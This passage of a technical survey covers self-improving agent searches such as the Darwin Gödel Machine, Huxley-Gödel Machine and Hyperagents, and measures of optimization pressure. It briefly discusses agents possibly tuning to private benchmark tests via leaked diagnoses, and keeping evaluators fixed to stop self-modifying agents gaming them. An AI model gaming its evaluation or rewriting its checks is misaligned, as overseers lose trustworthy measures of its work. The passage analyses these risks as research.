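They then added each change to the original agents separately. On MapGPT, most of AFlow's gain came from one edit that made the agent ignore small, noisy differences in elevation, which added 5.2 points by itself. KDLoop independently found a similar edit, and its version also helped two real robots. A search limited to rearranging model calls could not have made this improvement, because the fault was in the code that prepared the robot's observations. The edit is probably the best evidence so far that searching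 over code can find useful changes beyond the familiar patterns.

Even with access to the logs, the coding agents used only part of the evidence in them, and the searches often kept trying similar edits. Random variation between runs also made it hard to tell whether an edit had helped. On SmartWay, Meta Agent Search appeared to gain 4 points during the search, then lost 9 on the new episodes. Most of the loss came from one familiar addition, a vote over three samples, which lowered the success rate by 7 points when Zhou and colleagues tested it alone.

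## Agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the candidates are coding agents, and an agent produces a new candidate by editing a copy of its own code. The coding agent in Zhou and colleagues' searches rewrote only other agents' programs.

### From proof to testing

The idea of a self-improving machine is much older than language models. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, trace it to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1966 that machines able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". In the 1980s, the program EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as data and edited them, but its user had to judge the results and remove bad rules.

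Schmidhuber (2003), in *Goedel Machines*, proposed a machine that needs no such judge. A Gödel machine works on its task while searching for mathematical proofs. It rewrites its own code, including the proof search, only when it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility, a measure of how well it will do from then on. The proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting for some other rewrite, which is why Schmidhuber could prove that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal. However, Kurt Gödel's work in logic implies that some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful, so the machine will never make them.

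Nobody knows how to write such proofs for an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which sounds useful but may help or confuse the agent depending on the model's training and the task. The DGM therefore replaces the proof with a score on a programming benchmark. This makes the idea practical, but the score covers only the tasks in the benchmark, so it gives up the proof's guarantee about everything the machine will do later, including its later rewrites.

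Other researchers had already built self-modifying systems on language models. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) uses a meta agent to write other agents, then revises the meta agent according to how well those agents perform. Gödel Agent is a single system that both solves tasks and modifies itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues object that in both systems, skill at the tasks may have little to do with skill at self-modification. They therefore test their agent on programming, because rewriting an agent is also programming.

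The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), developed at about the same time, also rewrites its own code. In its cycle, as described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best agent so far becomes the meta agent, one of its sub-agents studies the archive and proposes an improvement, and another writes the code. The main difference is that the DGM can build on any agent in its archive, not only the best.

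### How the search works

The search starts with one simple agent built around a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has a tool for running shell commands and a tool for files, which can only show a whole file or replace it. The benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, the part of SWE-bench that people have checked to be solvable. Each of the 80 iterations produces one new agent:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
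2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a failure. It reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the parent's attempted solution, and the benchmark's tests with their results. It then proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent receives this request as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code, which creates the child.
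4. The child attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40 percent of these 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200.
5. The child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scored worse than its parent.

In step 1, agent $i$ has a score $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, and $n_i$ children that can edit code. Its weight and its probability of becoming the parent are

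$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\alpha_i - \alpha_0)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j},$$

with $\lambda = 10$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$. The first factor favors high scores, and the second favors agents with few children. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible.

Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Probability |
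|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.18 |

The best agent's probability of being chosen would have been 0.75 before it had any children. Now that it has four, the second-best agent is more likely to be chosen than the best, and even the weakest is chosen in about one round out of six.

The formula counts only an agent's working children, regardless of how good they are. An agent whose children are all broken therefore keeps its full weight, and the search continues to choose it.

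### Gains, ablations and cost

On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0 percent for the first agent to 50.0 percent for the best one. That was about the same as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but below the best commercial agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a second search on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, with o3-mini solving the tasks. The score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark scores are the better estimate because most of those tasks played no part in choosing the agent. SWE-bench has no equivalent figure, since the 50.0 percent comes from tasks used in the search.

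Three more experiments each changed one part of the method. In the first, the original agent made all the edits, so agents improved but the editor did not. The second had no archive, and each edit built on the latest working agent. The third always chose the best agent as the parent, as in SICA.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) | Children able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
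| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Original agent makes all edits | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

The archive mattered most. Without it, the search made almost no progress, because a bad edit damaged the agent that had to make the next one. The winning agent's ancestry includes two edits, at iterations 4 and 56, that lowered the score before later edits raised it to a new high.

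The version with a fixed editor is the main test of self-improvement. It is essentially Meta Agent Search applied to coding agents, and it gained 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench. If the difference between the runs isn't partly noise, self-improvement would account for roughly a third of the gain.

The last column suggests that it helped by producing more usable agents. Almost half of the full DGM's children could not edit code, compared with two thirds when the editor was fixed. Out of 80 children, that leaves about 41 usable agents instead of 26. A better programmer breaks its own code less often, so the search has more candidates to choose from. This supports the assumption that skill at programming tasks carries over to self-modification, at least in keeping the program working.

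The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with a few hundred dollars for a Meta Agent Search run. The two ablations, one with a fixed editor and one without an archive, cost about $10,000 each. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so 15 more working child agents would add about $5,000, and some of the best agents were also expensive to run. The ablations therefore compare equal numbers of iterations rather than equal spending. For $22,000, the fixed-editor version could have run about twice as long, although its progress had already slowed.

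### Do the improvements transfer?

If the search had merely adapted the agent to one model's habits, the gain should disappear with another model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the model inside the first agent and inside the best agent from each search:

| Benchmark | New model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
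| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper concludes that the improvements generalize across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot results hardly do. On Polyglot, the changes found by the search added 16.5 points with o3-mini but only about one point with either Claude model.

On SWE-bench, the first agent did no better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that something other than the model was limiting it. The cause was probably the file tool, which had to rewrite a whole file to change one line. The search produced a tool that edits parts of files, and a stronger model would benefit more from that change. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one new file, so the original tool's limitation matters less there. On Polyglot, the Claude models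 started at 32 percent or more, against 14.2 percent for o3-mini, and the search may have mainly fixed problems that only o3-mini had.

Testing each search's agent on the other benchmark gives more convincing evidence. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, close to the 30.7 percent scored by the agent from the Polyglot search. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the initial agent. The SWE-bench search seems to have found more generally useful changes, perhaps because its tasks require more kinds of work on a codebase.

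### The private tests

After an agent attempts a task, the diagnosing model, o1, reads SWE-bench's private tests, which determine whether the task counts as solved, and writes the request for the next edit. The agent never sees these tests while it works, but information about the answers could reach the next agent's code through o1's request. In the extreme case, that code could contain ready-made solutions.

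Zhang, Hu and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They report that they inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorized tests, and that the improvements often carry over to other tasks and models. They also prompted o1 for improvements that are not specific to any problem or repository.

This is good evidence against the worry about ready-made solutions, because they would not have helped on Polyglot. It is weaker evidence against milder forms of tuning. The first 60 tasks come from only two projects, Django and Sphinx, and a request that sounds general can still suit the way those projects write their tests. A final score on problems from other projects, with tests that o1 had never read, would have settled the question.

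### What the agents could not change

The agents could edit their prompts, their tools and the order of their steps. They could not change the models' weights, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a later version might rewrite its own training script. The archive rules, the parent-selection formula, the benchmark and the diagnosis step were also fixed. In the paper's main description, each parent analyzes its own logs, but in the experiments o1 analyzed them using a prompt that people had written.

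The DGM's self-reference is therefore narrower than its name suggests. An agent that becomes a better programmer will carry out the next request better, but it cannot influence what the request is or which agent receives it. A Gödel machine, by contrast, can rewrite all of its software, including the part that decides which rewrites to accept. Three successors to the DGM each changed one of its fixed parts.

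### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: choosing parents by their descendants

The DGM chooses parents by their scores, on the assumption that high-scoring agents will also produce high-scoring descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing each agent's selection score with the best result among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.285 for the DGM and 0.444 for SICA, so an agent that scores well may still produce poor descendants.

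Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) instead rates an agent by its whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The rating is the share of tests that the clade as a whole has passed:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}.$$

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 12 and 18. Agent B solves 24, and its children solve 30 and 33. A has the better score, but its clade has passed 60 of 180 tests, or 33 percent, while B's has passed 87, or 48 percent. HGM would usually choose B. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution based on these counts and picks the agent with the highest number, so it still occasionally picks agents with few results.

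This rating had a correlation of 0.778 with the later results when agents with more tests were given more weight. Without the weighting, the correlations were 0.512 for HGM and 0.406 for the DGM, a much smaller difference. On Polyglot, however, HGM was well ahead either way.

HGM also allocates its tests differently. The DGM tests each new agent on a fixed batch of tasks, even if the agent fails the first nine. HGM decides after every task whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one.

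| Method | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, so the savings in time are more convincing than the higher score. Each method could make 800 test attempts, enough for the DGM to fully test about 13 agents at 60 attempts each, far fewer than in its original run. The comparison shows that HGM works better on a small budget, but not which method would work better on a large one.

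Wang, Piękos and colleagues then ran HGM on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, starting from a better agent that solved 53.2 percent with GPT-5 mini. After 8,000 test attempts, the best agent solved 61.4 percent. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 percent. A leading human-designed agent using the same model scored 39.6 percent, one task fewer. The 5-point gain on new tasks is much smaller than the DGM's 30-point gain, but it better measures what self-modification adds to an agent that works properly from the start.

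They also prove that an exact version of the clade rating is enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests can be repeated under the same conditions, and that proofs take no time. The last two assumptions don't hold in Schmidhuber's original setting, where the machine has only one life and its proof search takes time. More importantly, nobody knows the exact rating in advance, because it is the expected performance of the best descendant at the end of the search. The theorem gives a reason to aim for this rating, but it doesn't guarantee that estimates from past tests are accurate.

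### Group-Evolving Agents: sharing discoveries between branches

In the DGM, an agent on one branch cannot use a tool invented by an agent on another branch. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) selects two parents at a time and pools their records: their edits to themselves, a failed task for each, and the logs. Both parents then use the whole pool to decide how to change. The selection rule multiplies an agent's score by the square root of its novelty, which measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from those solved by the most similar agents.

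Weng and colleagues' method reached 71.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3 percent on Polyglot, compared with 56.7 and 68.3 percent for a version of the DGM that produced the same number of agents. They switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the SWE-bench search and the last half of the Polyglot search, so the rise from 20.0 to 71.0 percent on SWE-bench reflects both better agent code and a better model. The 14-point lead over the DGM is more informative because the DGM runs made the same switch at the same stage.

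### Hyperagents: making the meta agent editable

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine the diagnosis step in *Hyperagents*. They argue that the DGM can improve its own ability to improve only because its test tasks and its self-modifications are both programming. If the task were writing poetry, an agent that got better at it would not get better at editing its own code. Adding another agent to improve the meta agent doesn't solve this, because the new agent would itself be fixed and would need another agent to improve it, and so on without end.

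A hyperagent avoids the regress by using a single program that contains both a task agent, which solves the task, and a meta agent, which can edit any part of the program, including itself. This is a form of the higher-order design that Hu and colleagues left for future work. The first meta agent is told little more than to modify any part of the code.

On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the DGM, going from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the full benchmark. The advantage appears outside programming. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and another was to write the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. These are median test scores over five runs:

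| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM with a diagnosis prompt rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent throughout | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros in the second column make the progress look larger than it was. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and random guessing would get half the decisions right. Hyperagents did not beat the DGM with the rewritten prompt by a statistically significant margin, but the practical benefit is that nobody had to rewrite the prompt.

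Another experiment tested whether the meta agents had learned something general about improving agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper-review and robotics runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad math problems. They froze the meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations. Almost all of the benefit came from the evolved meta agent. The median improvement was zero with the original meta agent and task agent, 0.100 with only the evolved task agent, 0.620 with only the evolved meta agent, and 0.630 with both.

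The evolved meta agents had written themselves a tool that tracks scores across generations and a memory for conclusions. They noted, for example, that an edit had overcorrected and made the agent accept 94 percent of papers. Both additions are useful in any search, but the math grader also started from zero because of its output format, so part of what transferred may be the ability to notice and fix such faults. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the search for 200 iterations with an editable meta agent, it reached 0.640 starting from the evolved hyperagents and 0.610 starting from scratch, a difference that could easily be chance. The evolved meta agents gave the search a head start, but there is no clear evidence that they let it reach a higher level.

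Hyperagents still cannot change the model, the tasks, the evaluator or the number of iterations. Parent selection was also fixed, except in a preliminary experiment. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept these parts fixed partly for safety and to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation. They state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) have since used a similar pair of agents to design optimization algorithms. One agent edits the algorithm's code, and the other edits both agents' instructions.

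### Self-improving agents and AI research in 2026

AI systems now do much of the work that the DGM was meant to automate, mostly without a DGM-style search. Clark (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research* that they have automated a major part of AI research and development, since they write much of the code and increasingly test it. He cites estimates that in 2022 models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds, and that by early 2026 they did so on tasks that take about 12 hours. Models have also begun to change other models' weights, which the DGM did not do. The Decoder reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt.

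Inventing a better method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. They could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best attempt achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies. It notes that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, which is not the case in much of AI research.

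The DGM and its successors depend on tests that a program either passes or fails, so the search can check hundreds of attempts without a person. Their results are therefore evidence that agents can improve their own tools when a reliable score is available, but only weak evidence that agents could direct a research program.

This assessment may not hold for long. In June 2026, the evaluation group METR (2026) judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the relevant abilities were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

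## How much optimization pressure the searches exert

Optimization pressure is how far a search moves the outcome away from what the proposer would have produced without feedback from the metric. The proposer is whatever writes or samples the candidates, which in a search over code is the meta agent. A search under weak pressure mostly returns something the proposer was likely to write anyway, while one under strong pressure can return designs the proposer would almost never write, including designs that raise the score for a bad reason. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tried 80 agents in two weeks, cost about $22,000 and gained 30 points, but none of these figures measures how much optimization pressure it exerted.

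Computing time is a poor guide to optimization pressure. AFlow runs each workflow five times on its validation questions, which takes five times as much computing time as one run but adds no candidates. The gain in score can also mislead. The first paper-reviewing agent in the hyperagents experiments scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and one obvious fix to such an agent can raise the score more than a long search does. A large search space doesn't imply strong pressure either. Meta Agent Search can in theory reach any Python program, but each search chose among 25 or 30 new ones.

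### Counting bits

One way to measure a search is to ask how small a target it hit. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the share that are at least as good as the one achieved, and takes a logarithm:

$$\text{bits} = -\log_2(\text{share of outcomes at least as good}).$$

If one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, the process has exerted 10 bits of optimization.

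The share depends on a baseline, the probability each outcome would have without any optimization. The phrase "think step by step" has 18 characters, counting spaces. Suppose no other phrase of that length works as well. Someone typing letters and spaces at random would produce it once in $27^{18}$ attempts, so finding it takes 86 bits of optimization. A meta agent that has learned from papers on prompting might put it in half of its prompts, and against that baseline finding it takes one bit. The other 85 bits come from the people who discovered the phrase and from the model's training.

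Yudkowsky argues that people aren't impressed by a solution they find obvious, however hard a chimpanzee would find it, because their baseline already includes human intelligence. The baseline for measuring what a workflow search adds should likewise include the proposer's own ability, so it should be the proposer's output without feedback.

Readers of the post objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. One of them later distinguished power, which is judged by the result, from effort, which depends on the number of rounds and the resources each one uses, and called the effort "pressure". The objection is fair for comparing the efficiency of two searches. It matters less for measuring how far a search has moved the outcome, since a search can use many resources and select very little.

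The simplest search, best-of-n, draws $n$ candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, $1/(n+1)$ of the proposer's outputs would score at least as well as the winner. That share is one in 31 (about 5 bits) for 30 candidates and one in 81 (6.3 bits) for 80. By the same calculation, a single random draw gets 1 bit, although it involves no selection.

### The divergence of best-of-n

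A second measure starts at zero. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the distribution $P$ of a search's results with the distribution $Q$ of the proposer's unselected outputs:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right].$$

Optimization pressure is zero if the search changes nothing, and it grows as the results become less typical of what the proposer generates. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

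For best-of-n, the divergence takes only a few steps to derive. Let $u$ be the share of the proposer's outputs that score lower than a given candidate. Before selection, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ candidates ranks below $u$ only if all of them do, which has probability $u^n$, so the winner's rank has the density $n u^{n-1}$. Therefore

$$D = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

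Thirty candidates give 2.43 nats (3.5 bits), eighty give 3.39 nats (4.9 bits), and a thousand give only 8.5 bits. Each doubling of the number of candidates adds slightly less than one bit.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is an upper bound. In the paper's simplest counterexample to exactness, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even a million draws can only make the better one certain, which is one bit of optimization pressure. The formula is close to exact when the proposer seldom produces the same output twice, or more precisely when $n^2\delta$ is far below 1, where $\delta$ is the probability of its most likely output.

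The formula should be nearly right for code, because a meta agent rarely writes exactly the same program twice. But it overstates the pressure on the general kind of design, because the meta agent often proposes the same kind again. In a search on the MATH benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in full, most of AFlow's changes add or alter a step that picks among several answers, so twenty such candidates contain far fewer than twenty different ideas.

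*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a family of related divergences. The strictest of them approaches $\ln n$, so best-of-n makes no output more than $n$ times as likely as in a single sample. If a meta agent writes a certain trick into one program in 100,000, the best of 80 programs will contain it in at most one search in 1,250 on average.

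Even so, a few bits are enough to make a winner look good. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of $n$ candidates beats a fresh draw at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, and comes close to this limit when ties are rare. With thirty candidates, the limit is 97 percent. This is the win rate on the measured score, and the win rate on true quality may be lower.

### Why a sequential search can go further

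The main methods all build new candidates on earlier results instead of drawing them independently, which lets optimization pressure accumulate. Suppose a workflow has ten parts and a search can test thirty candidates. The search could generate thirty complete workflows independently and keep the best, which exerts 3.5 bits of optimization pressure. Or it could try three versions of each part in turn, keeping the best each time. Each choice is then a best-of-3, worth 0.62 bits, and if the parts don't affect one another, the ten choices add up to 6.2 bits. A particular combination of parts can become up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ times as likely this way, compared with up to 30 times when choosing among complete workflows.

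The advantage depends on scores that can distinguish the three versions. If luck decides which version is chosen, that version is another random draw from the proposer, and the choice adds no optimization pressure. The advantage also depends on each part helping separately. The two prompts of the encyclopedia pipeline did not help separately.

### How much the feedback can carry

When a proposer sees only scores, the number of possible scores limits the optimization pressure. On the ARC puzzles, Hu and colleagues ran each candidate five times on each of 20 puzzles, so a candidate could succeed on anywhere from 0 to 100 attempts. A score with 101 possible values carries at most $\log_2 101 = 6.66$ bits, so the scores from 25 rounds carry at most about 166 bits.

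To see why this limits the search, imagine a sham version in which the meta agent receives random numbers instead of scores, with all 101 values equally likely. Any particular series of 25 scores, including the one from the real search, has a probability of $101^{-25}$ in the sham version. The real search therefore cannot make any design more than $101^{25}$ times as likely as the sham one does, and the divergence between the two is at most $25 \log_2 101$ bits. (The scores of the five hand-designed agents in the starting archive could add another 33 bits. The meta agent also reads error messages when its code crashes, which the count leaves out.)

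The true figure is much lower, because most agents get similar scores and part of each score is luck. If a share $r$ of the variance in scores reflects real differences between designs, and both the differences and the luck are normally distributed, each score gives about $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-r)$ bits of information about the design's quality. At $r = 0.5$, that is half a bit per score, or 12.5 bits for the whole search.

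The ceiling no longer applies when the proposer reads logs, as it does in AFlow and the DGM. Even at one bit per character, a 3,000-character log could carry 18 times as much information as all the scores in the ARC search. Most of that information is irrelevant to the design, but a single useful line can be enough to improve it.

In AFlow's MATH search, the metric influenced the design through one informed revision, before there was any set of candidates to choose from. In that first revision, the meta agent told the executor to put the final answer in a LaTeX box, the format that the grader looked for. Nobody had told the meta agent the grading rule, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it picked up the pattern from the logs. It could not have learned the format from the score alone. In a later branch from the same starting point, the prompt asked only for a clear and concise answer.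 That branch scored 43.4 percent, below the blank template's 48.7 percent, though Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score partly to the absence of the Python step that the first revision had added.

### The methods side by side

The methods differ in all of these respects:

| Method | Candidates | Rollouts per candidate | Feedback to the proposer | What may change | Cost of a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
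| GEPA | as many as fit into 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts | 3, then all Pareto questions if the score improves | scores, run records, written feedback | prompts | $86 for all GPT-4.1 mini runs |
| GPTSwarm (general knowledge) | 800 sampled graphs | 1 | scores | connections | $5.32 |
| MaAS (competition math) | 4 per training question | 1 | correctness and cost, plus a model's review of the runs | choice of operators, their prompts and structure | $3.38 |
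| Meta Agent Search | 25 or 30 | 100 on ARC, 128 or 160 elsewhere | scores, error messages | all the code of one function | $500 on ARC, $300 elsewhere |
| AFlow (competition math) | 20 | 595 | scores, earlier changes, logs with correct answers | prompts and the code between calls | $22.50 |
| DGM (SWE-bench) | 80 | 10, 60 or 200 | scores, logs, private tests | the agent's prompts, tools and steps | $22,000 |

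AFlow's published scores are consistent with 119 questions run five times each, which gives 595 rollouts. Its cost figure comes from the MaAS comparison, in which the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini also wrote the workflows.

The most expensive search in the table cost about 6,500 times as much as the cheapest, mainly because repairing real software takes long rollouts with an expensive model. According to Zhang, Hu and colleagues, testing an agent on 60 tasks cost $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot, where the agents used the cheaper o3-mini. The DGM tried 80 agents on each benchmark, so its Polyglot search chose among as many candidates at a seventieth of the cost per test.

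The number of rollouts is also a misleading measure of optimization pressure. AFlow's search on MATH used about 12,000 rollouts to compare 20 workflows. GPTSwarm used 800, each on a different sampled graph, and each result had little effect on the search. AFlow's extra rollouts made its choice among a few candidates more reliable.

### Compared with reinforcement learning on weights

Reinforcement learning can apply far more pressure, because it scores every attempt and uses the scores to update the model. In the comparison between GEPA and GRPO, each GRPO run took 24,000 rollouts. If each rollout ended in a pass or fail, the results could carry up to 24,000 bits, about 145 times the ceiling for the scores of the ARC search. Meta Agent Search used 100 rollouts to produce one score for one program. GRPO also made 500 successive updates, each starting from the weights the previous one had produced,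 so $\ln n$ does not limit how far the model can move.

Developers often limit this movement on purpose. The standard objective, as Beirami and colleagues write it, is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for the reply $y$ to the prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. A small $\beta$ therefore means strong pressure. Workflow searches have no such setting. Their pressure depends indirectly on the number of rounds, the selection rule and the feedback.

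More optimization pressure does not always produce better results. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n won at least as often as reinforcement learning for the same divergence from the original model. GEPA outscored GRPO on most tasks with far fewer rollouts.

Optimization pressure from reinforcement learning changes which replies the model tends to give, including replies to prompts that were not in the training. Pressure from a workflow search changes only which prompts the frozen model receives and which of its replies the program uses. The model's probability of giving a particular reply to a given prompt stays the same.

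Some of the resulting programs also select among their own attempts each time they run. The winning ARC agent writes five programs and discards those that fail every example. Keeping the best of five adds at most 1.2 bits of optimization pressure to each answer, beyond what the search applied to the design. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent starts again, up to twice, if its solution changes no files other than tests.

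### Prior knowledge or selection

Much of what a search appears to achieve may come from knowledge the proposer already had. People also write some of that knowledge into the instructions. The prompt for Meta Agent Search points to the literature on agents, and AFlow's prompt recommends familiar patterns and states that complex graphs may give better results.

Two controls would separate the sources of a search's gains. The average score of workflows written without feedback would measure the proposer's knowledge. The best score among thirty such workflows would add the effect of selection, and any further gain from the full search would come from feedback. The papers on Meta Agent Search and the DGM report neither control, though later work has tested whether showing the meta agent its earlier designs helps.

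Among the Meta Agent Search experiments, Hu and colleagues' run from an empty archive comes closest to separating the meta agent's prior knowledge from the effect of selection. The search beat every hand-designed agent on all four benchmarks, and the meta agent evidently didn't need to see those agents as examples. But it still saw the scores of its own designs, so the experiment can't fully separate the two.

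AFlow's search on MATH is more informative. The blank template scored 48.7 percent on the validation questions. The meta agent's first change, which added a step that writes and runs Python code, raised this to 52.4. Two later improvements raised it to 52.8 and then 55.1, the search's best score. More than half of the gain came from the first proposal, before AFlow had compared any alternatives. The logs helped with that proposal, but running code is an obvious idea for a calculation, and the meta agent had a ready-made operator for it.

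GPTSwarm's random controls also did well. Random graphs accounted for 4.5 of the 11 points gained on the crosswords, and random search beat GPTSwarm's method in the later test with small models.

Selection seems to have mattered much more in the DGM. The version without an archive kept each new agent that could still edit code, whatever its score, and gained only 3 points on SWE-bench instead of 30. So the model's knowledge was not enough when every edit had to build on the last one, good or bad. This is a harsh control, and a fairer test of what the proposer can do without feedback on its own work would be to make 80 separate edits of the original agent and keep the best one. This would probably cost about $10,000, like the version in which the original agent made every edit.

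The difference between the methods fits the tasks they are used on. A workflow for math problems is short, and a language model's training data describes dozens of them, so its first attempt is likely to be good. A coding agent needs many changes that work together, and a model can't easily predict which version of a new tool will work well for it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues observed that different implementations of the same editing feature led to very different scores.

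### Overshoot from picking the best score

Part of any winner's lead is luck. Suppose that 80 agents all truly solve 20 percent of tasks, and each attempts 60. The standard error of a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{60}} = 0.052,$$

or 5.2 percentage points. The highest of 80 independent scores lies on average about 2.4 standard errors above the mean, so the luckiest agent would appear 12 to 13 points better than the rest. A search could report a rise from 20 to more than 32 percent without having improved anything.

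The DGM gained 30 points, more than luck of this kind can explain. Luck probably inflated its score by well under 12 points. Only about 41 of the 80 agents could edit code and went on to the larger test, which lowers the estimate to about 11. The leading agents then attempted 140 more tasks. An 11-point overestimate on the first 60 tasks adds only about 3 points to an agent's score on all 200, although choosing the best of the retested agents adds a little more.

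The agents also attempted the same tasks with the same model. If a task is unusually easy, all their scores rise and their relative positions don't change. When half of the error variance is shared this way, the overshoot is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.5}$, which reduces it from about 12.5 points to 9.

Shared errors cause a different problem when the winning agent is used on new tasks, because the whole task set may favor a certain kind of change. Of the DGM's 200 SWE-bench tasks, 153 come from Django, a web framework, and the rest come from two other projects. Rerunning an agent on the same tasks would not show that an edit helps mainly with Django.

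The Polyglot search gained 24 points on the 50 tasks used for selection but only 16.5 on the full benchmark, nearly a third less. With so few selection tasks, this difference is only slightly more than one standard error, but its direction and rough size are what one would expect from overshoot.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also repeated the Polyglot search, and three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The method therefore works reliably, but repeating it doesn't remove the overestimate. Each run selects its highest-scoring agent, whose score is partly luck, so all three scores are likely to be too high.

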